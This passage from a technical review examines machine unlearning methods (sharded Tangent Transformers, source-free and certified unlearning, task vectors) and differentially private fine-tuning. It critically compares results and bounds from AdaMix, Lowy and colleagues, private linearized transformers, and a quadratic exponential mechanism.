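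When Liu and colleagues dropped 25 of 50 shards, accuracy fell by 4.0%. They compared the Tangent Transformer with SISA, an established method that also drops shards but has to run a separate model for each one. The Tangent Transformer was more accurate on every dataset and for every number of dropped shards, by 11.0% on average.

However, sharding lowers accuracy even before anyone asks for a deletion. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 84.3% without shards, 81.3% with ten and 75.7% with 50. On the dataset of car models, it fell from 67.2% to 41.5%. Linearity limits the drop. When Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of transformers fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 50 separate shards, accuracy was only 62.2%.

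Dropping shards also wastes a lot of data. If deletion requests arrive at random, about 34 are enough to affect half of 50 equal shards, so the operator would throw away half the dataset to remove 34 images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not scale to many requests. As an alternative, they retrain only the affected shard on its remaining samples, which was 50 times faster than retraining on everything. Deleting half of the dataset this way lowered accuracy by 6.2%.

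### Unlearning without the original data

Both methods can require data that the operator no longer has. ML-Forgetting uses the retained samples to compute g_r and H_r, and retraining a shard requires the rest of that shard. Two papers from a group at the University of California, Riverside, avoid needing the original data by using mixed-linear networks, the same architecture that ML-Forgetting uses.

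In *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025) estimate H_r from the trained weights and the samples to be deleted. They perturb the weights at random many times, record how the loss on the deleted samples changes, and fit a Hessian to those changes. The method assumes that the loss on the retained samples would change in much the same way. This is reasonable when the deleted samples are drawn at random, as in their experiments, but less so when they are one person's unusual photographs.

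One test used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and a ResNet-18 with its last few layers linearized. After 10% of the data was deleted, the model's test accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 63.7% for a retrained model and 63.3% for a removal step with the true Hessian. Larger deletions hurt a plain linear classifier on CIFAR-10 more. It matched retraining after a 5% deletion, but was two points worse after 10% and 14 points worse after 15%. Using more perturbations might narrow the 14-point gap, since increasing them from 500 to 1,000 eliminated the two-point gap at 10%.

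In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) take the Hessian from a surrogate dataset that resembles the original. They then add enough noise to guarantee that, even in the worst case, an observer can barely distinguish the resulting weights from those of a retrained model, within limits ε and δ like those of differential privacy. The less the surrogate resembles the original, the more noise this takes. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, so they chose mixed-linear networks, which meet this condition. On CIFAR-10, after a 10% deletion, test accuracy was 85.2% and a membership attack was right 52.1% of the time, close to guessing.

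The certificate holds only if the operator knows how far the surrogate dataset is from the original. In practice, the operator has to estimate this distance without the original data, and Basaran and colleagues accept that the guarantee may then be weaker. Their surrogate was also an easy case because it came from CIFAR-10 itself.

### Certificates without convexity

A worst-case certificate no longer requires a convex loss. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives one for ordinary networks without any assumption about the loss. One version of the method first shrinks the trained weights to a fixed maximum length. It then fine-tunes on the retained data, capping the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. None of these steps uses the deleted samples, so each one further reduces what the weights reveal about them. Once there has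 been enough noise to meet the target ε and δ, normal fine-tuning restores the accuracy.

The method saves much less computation than ML-Forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a network with 20,000 weights reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes and 50% in 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30. With a small non-linear classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% on CIFAR-100, and retraining took 34. Koloskova and colleagues expect difficulties with very large models, because the noise does more damage in networks with more weights. Convexity can still greatly reduce the computation needed for deletion, but ML-Forgetting's fast deletions had no comparable certificate.

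Some researchers unlearn data by fine-tuning a model, sometimes a linearized one, on the data to be forgotten and subtracting the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original weights. In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2026, first posted in 2025), Shi and Wang argue that this also disturbs what the model learned from the retained data, even if the model is linearized. They instead search along a curved path between the original weights and those produced by an existing unlearning method.

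Their objection does not apply to the removal step, which uses the curvature of the retained data to correct for that disturbance. In the one-weight example, training on the third sample alone gives a weight of 2. Subtracting 2 from 9/7 gives −5/7, far from the retrained weight of 5/6. With a single weight, the operator could fix this by subtracting a smaller multiple of the task vector. With millions of weights, the task vector can point in the wrong direction, in which case subtracting any multiple of it will not give the retrained weights.

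## Does the convex setting make private training more accurate?

A convex loss allows stronger proofs about the accuracy of private training, but the practical gain so far is small. In the one direct test, a linearized transformer was far more accurate than an ordinary one when many weights of each were trained privately. But it was less than two percentage points more accurate than a model with only its last layer trained.

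### Private gradient descent

Private gradient descent computes a separate gradient for every training sample and shortens any that is longer than a threshold τ to length τ. This step is known as clipping. The algorithm then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise n with standard deviation στ to every coordinate before it changes the weights:

w → w − η ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + n )

Here η is the learning rate. Adding or removing one sample changes the sum by at most τ, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. The most common version, DP-SGD, uses random batches. AdaMix, introduced for image classifiers in *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2022), uses every sample at every step.

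Each step leaks a little information, so someone has to count the steps. T steps leak as much as a single noisy release with parameter μ = √T/σ, and for any ε the corresponding δ is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Golatkar and colleagues express the total privacy cost as ρ = μ²/2, which equals T/(2σ²). (Three propositions in their paper have T² in place of T, which conflicts with the paper's own lemma on combining steps.) They set σ to 20 and δ to 0.00001. With these values, ε = 1 allows about 28 steps and ε = 3 about 206. Taken literally, the version with T² would allow only five and 14.

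Doubling the noise level σ allows four times as many steps at the same ε. Golatkar and colleagues found that more noise with more steps gave better accuracy, so they advise using the largest σ that the available compute allows.

None of this accounting requires a convex loss. Clipping limits each sample's effect on a step whatever the shape of the loss, so the privacy guarantee holds equally for an ordinary deep network. Convexity helps with accuracy. For a convex loss with a penalty on the distance from some reference weights w_ref, Golatkar and colleagues prove that private gradient descent gets close to the lowest possible training loss. After enough steps, the remaining gap is at most proportional to

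√d · τ · ‖w* − w_ref‖ / (N√ρ)

where d is the number of weights, w* the best weights and N the number of samples. Gradient descent on a non-convex loss has no such general guarantee, with or without noise.

### Why AdaMix trains only the last layer

The factor √d comes from adding independent noise to every weight, which gives the noise vector a length of about στ√d. For MIT-67, the last layer of ResNet-50 connects 2,048 features to 67 classes, so it has 137,216 weights. With σ = 20, the noise has a length of about 7,400τ. The dataset has about 5,000 private training images, so the sum of their clipped gradients has a length of at most 5,000τ. Training still works because the noise spreads over all directions and partly averages out over many steps, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

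ResNet-50 with a 67-class last layer has about 24 million weights. Training all of them instead of only the last layer would make the noise vector about 13 times longer. Linearizing the network would make the loss convex but would not shorten the noise vector.

AdaMix therefore trains only a logistic regression on the network's last-layer features. Golatkar and colleagues cite LQF once, as an example of convex fine-tuning of deep models, but they don't linearize the network or use Jacobian-vector products. Their loss is convex but not quadratic. They accept the limits of last-layer training because fine-tuning more layers may add little accuracy, while privacy protection reduces accuracy more when there are more weights to train.

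### What public data adds

AdaMix assumes that the operator has a few labelled images for the task that need no privacy protection. The experiments used two or five such images per class, less than a tenth of the number of private images.

AdaMix first trains the classifier on the public images alone, which brings the starting weights closer to w* and so reduces the distance in the bound above. At each private step, it also computes the gradients of the public images and sets the clipping threshold τ to the 90th percentile of their lengths. Gradient lengths vary widely during training, so a fixed threshold would sometimes clip too much or add needless noise. AdaMix then finds the main directions of the total public gradient and projects the private gradients onto them before adding noise. Finally, it adds the public gradient to the update without noise. None of these uses of the public images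 increases ε.

Starting from public data helped most, followed by the clipping threshold and then the projection. With ResNet-50, the projection kept 2,000 dimensions. If these were 2,000 of the 2,048 features, the projection reduced the length of the noise vector by only about 1%, which would explain why it helped so little.

The test errors on six datasets, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Not private | Public images only | Fully private, ε = 1 | AdaMix, ε = 1 | Fully private, ε = 3 | AdaMix, ε = 3 |
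|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 12.3 | 40.2 | 95.1 | 39.5 | 81.4 | 36.1 |
| CUB-200 | 32.0 | 64.0 | 96.8 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 59.2 |
| Stanford Dogs | 10.1 | 16.6 | 33.9 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 12.7 |
| MIT-67 | 25.2 | 43.6 | 69.6 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 33.0 |
| Oxford Pets | 7.2 | 12.8 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Caltech-256 | 14.6 | 24.9 | 60.7 | 23.7 | 27.2 | 20.9 |

"Fully private" training treats all the images as private and starts from zero weights. On MIT-67 at ε = 3, AdaMix had an error of 33.0%, compared with 43.6% for training on the public images alone, 43.0% for fully private training and 25.2% for training without privacy. AdaMix recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by discarding the private images.

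At ε = 1, most of AdaMix's advantage over fully private training came from having public images. Compared with non-private training, fully private training raised the error by 311% on average, and AdaMix raised it by 92%. Training on the public images alone, which keeps the private images perfectly private, raised it by 102%. The private images contributed more at ε = 3, where AdaMix's average increase was 68%.

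Golatkar and colleagues write that public-only training is always significantly better than fully private training. Their results support this at ε = 1, but at ε = 3 public-only training is 0.5 to 0.7 points worse on Stanford Dogs, MIT-67 and Oxford Pets.

Fully private training might also do better with a larger σ and more steps, since 28 or 206 steps may be too few when starting from zero, while AdaMix starts from a trained classifier. For every method, the stated ε doesn't account for the privacy lost in choosing the learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues tried several rates and reported the best, and that choice can reveal something about the private data.

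Public data can also be text. With CLIP, Golatkar and colleagues used encodings of the class names as starting weights for the classifier. This worked better than starting from zero but worse than starting from a few public images. AdaMix also improved on public-only training when the public and private images came from different domains, such as photographs and paintings. Its advantage disappeared once there were about as many public images as private ones.

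### Limits on what public data can do

Golatkar and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of privacy when w_ref comes from one pass through N_pub public samples. If the public and private samples come from the same distribution and the expected loss is strongly convex, privacy adds at most

4√d L² / (c √N_pub · N √(2ρ))

to the expected error. L is the largest possible gradient length, and c measures how strongly the expected loss curves. They describe this as the first proof that even a very small public dataset can improve private learning on convex problems.

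Later work on worst cases qualifies that statement. An operator with some public data always has two simple alternatives: train on the public data alone, or treat it as private and run the best private algorithm on everything. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, ask whether any method can do better. For estimating the mean of a set of d-dimensional samples, they prove that the smallest squared error any method can guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

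min{ 1/N_pub , d/(N²ε²) + 1/N }

The better of the two alternatives already achieves this.

Estimating a mean is a simple case of the problem in AdaMix's theorem, because the mean minimizes the squared distance to the samples. Up to logarithmic factors, AdaMix's bound is proportional to the geometric mean of 1/N_pub and d/(N²ε²). A geometric mean is never below the smaller of its two numbers. For example, if the two quantities are 0.01 and 0.0001, their geometric mean is 0.001, ten times the smaller one. The theorem therefore shows that public data improves on a bound for private training from a poor starting point, but not that AdaMix beats the better alternative.

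The lower bound is compatible with AdaMix's experimental results because it concerns the hardest possible data and leaves out constant factors, which can matter a lot in practice. The proof also requires ε to be below roughly 1/log(Nd), or about 0.05 for a problem the size of MIT-67, while AdaMix's experiments used ε values of 1 and 3. Lowy and colleagues also designed algorithms that give private samples less weight and add correspondingly less noise. On CIFAR-10, these reduced the error of logistic regression by 8–9% compared with the simple alternatives, even when the private alternative also started from weights trained on public data.

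### Is the public data really public?

An ε of 1 protects only the people in the private dataset, not those whose photographs are in the public images or the pre-training data. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have raised this objection to private learning that starts from models trained on web data. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) summarize their concerns in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. Public data is more useful when it resembles the private data, but they add that the assumption that public data is harmless becomes more doubtful as this resemblance increases.

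Golatkar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They define public data as data without privacy concerns, but note that data from public sources may still need protection. Under this definition, the operator has to find suitable images, much as ML-Forgetting requires the operator to find core data. In their experiments, they avoided this difficulty by taking the public images from the same datasets as the private ones.

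The guarantee can fail on Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet. ResNet-50 was probably pretrained on many of these "private" images, and noise added to the last layer cannot remove what the earlier layers learned from them. The figures for this dataset are therefore weak evidence of the accuracy an operator could get on dog photographs that are actually private.

The objection also applies to a private version of LQF, because linearization depends on good pre-trained weights. If the pre-training data is sensitive, using a convex loss during fine-tuning does not protect it.

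### Private Tangent Transformers

Liu and colleagues tested whether linearization helps by privately training the last attention block of ViT-L/16 in both linearized and ordinary form. The two forms have the same number of weights, so clipping and noise affect equally many numbers. The team also tried training only the block's biases or only its normalization weights, which are far fewer. All runs used cross-entropy, so the linearized problem was convex but not quadratic.

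The accuracies, in percent, were as follows. "Best" is the highest of the three results for the whole block, the biases and the normalization weights.

| Dataset and ε | Whole block, linearized | Whole block, ordinary | Best linearized | Best ordinary | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200, ε = 1 | 46.3 | 11.0 | 46.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| CUB-200, ε = 3 | 72.2 | 57.4 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
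| CUB-200, ε = 8 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Stanford Cars, ε = 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Stanford Cars, ε = 3 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Stanford Cars, ε = 8 | 26.8 | 16.6 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 26.2 |

Linearization raised accuracy on CUB-200 from 11.0% to 46.3% when the whole block was trained at ε = 1. Liu and colleagues attribute such gains to convexity. Another likely reason is that noise in one layer of an ordinary block distorts the inputs of the next layer, whereas in a linearized block the effects of the noise add up.

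The ordinary block was nearly as accurate as the linearized one when only its biases or normalization weights were trained. Linearization reduces the damage from adding noise to many weights, but training fewer weights can avoid most of that damage. Training only the last layer, which is already a convex problem, gave 44.9% accuracy on CUB-200 at ε = 1. The best linearized variant beat last-layer training by at most 1.8 points on CUB-200 and 1.3 points on Stanford Cars, and was slightly less accurate on Stanford Cars at ε = 1.

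Linearization also didn't make private training accurate on Stanford Cars, a task very different from ImageNet. Even at ε = 8, the best private accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 67.2% for the linearized block without privacy.

Accuracy differences of a point or two are hard to interpret because the added noise makes results vary from run to run. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 97.5% to 98.1% at ε = 1 and from 95.4% to 96.6% at ε = 0.5. A small dataset such as CUB-200 probably produces more variation. Liu and colleagues report a single accuracy for each setting, with no error bars and no value for δ, so the lead over last-layer training could be partly luck. The 35-point gap between the two forms of the whole block is much too large to be explained by luck.

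Bao and Bindschaedler also reproduced the original results of all 11 recent private training methods they tested, but only seven kept their full advantage on other datasets or networks. AdaMix was not among the 11. In a comparison of which weights to fine-tune, only training the last layer performed well across all six datasets. On Caltech-256 it reached 80.7%, against 30.6% for training the whole network. On images of skin lesions, however, training the whole network did better, reaching 72.3% against 67.8% for the last layer.

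### Sampling weights from a quadratic loss

AdaMix and the private Tangent Transformers use convexity to train better under noise, but their privacy guarantees don't depend on convexity. *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models* (Tran, Ramirez and colleagues, May 2026) instead bases its guarantee on a quadratic loss. Its algorithm draws the final weights once, at random, with low-loss weights more likely to be drawn. It needs no noisy training steps, and its guarantee has δ = 0.

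The probability of choosing weights w is proportional to

exp( −ε L̃(w) / (2Δ) )

where L̃ is the approximate loss and Δ limits how much one sample can change it. Drawing from such a distribution is normally intractable for a neural network. If L̃ is quadratic, however, it becomes a normal distribution with

mean w₀ − H⁻¹g and covariance (2Δ/ε) H⁻¹

A Newton step from the pre-trained weights w₀ gives the mean. The sampled weights vary less in directions where the loss curves sharply, so the randomness reduces accuracy less. With squared error, L̃ is the loss of the linearized network plus a penalty on the distance from w₀, the same form that LQF uses. Tran and colleagues do not cite LQF, and they use the sampled weights in the original network.

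They also restrict the weights to within a distance R of w₀, because without a limit one sample could change the loss by any amount. A larger R requires more noise, but a smaller R may exclude the best weights. To save computation, they sample in a random subspace with far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

One test used a small network pre-trained on clean images of handwritten digits and fine-tuned on noisy ones. DP-SGD was more accurate at small ε, but its accuracy hardly improved beyond ε = 1. The new method overtook it at large ε and came close to the accuracy of non-private training with the same squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, it was not competitive. On hospital mortality data, DP-SGD performed about the same at every ε. Noise should matter little when ε is large, so poor tuning may have limited its performance.

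The guarantee also requires a value of Δ that covers every possible sample. In the experiments, Tran and colleagues estimated the necessary limits from their data and added 10%. An unusual record could exceed such an estimate, and the estimate depends on private data, so the stated ε is not strictly guaranteed. Their largest network had 6,722 weights, and they left models with millions of weights to future work.
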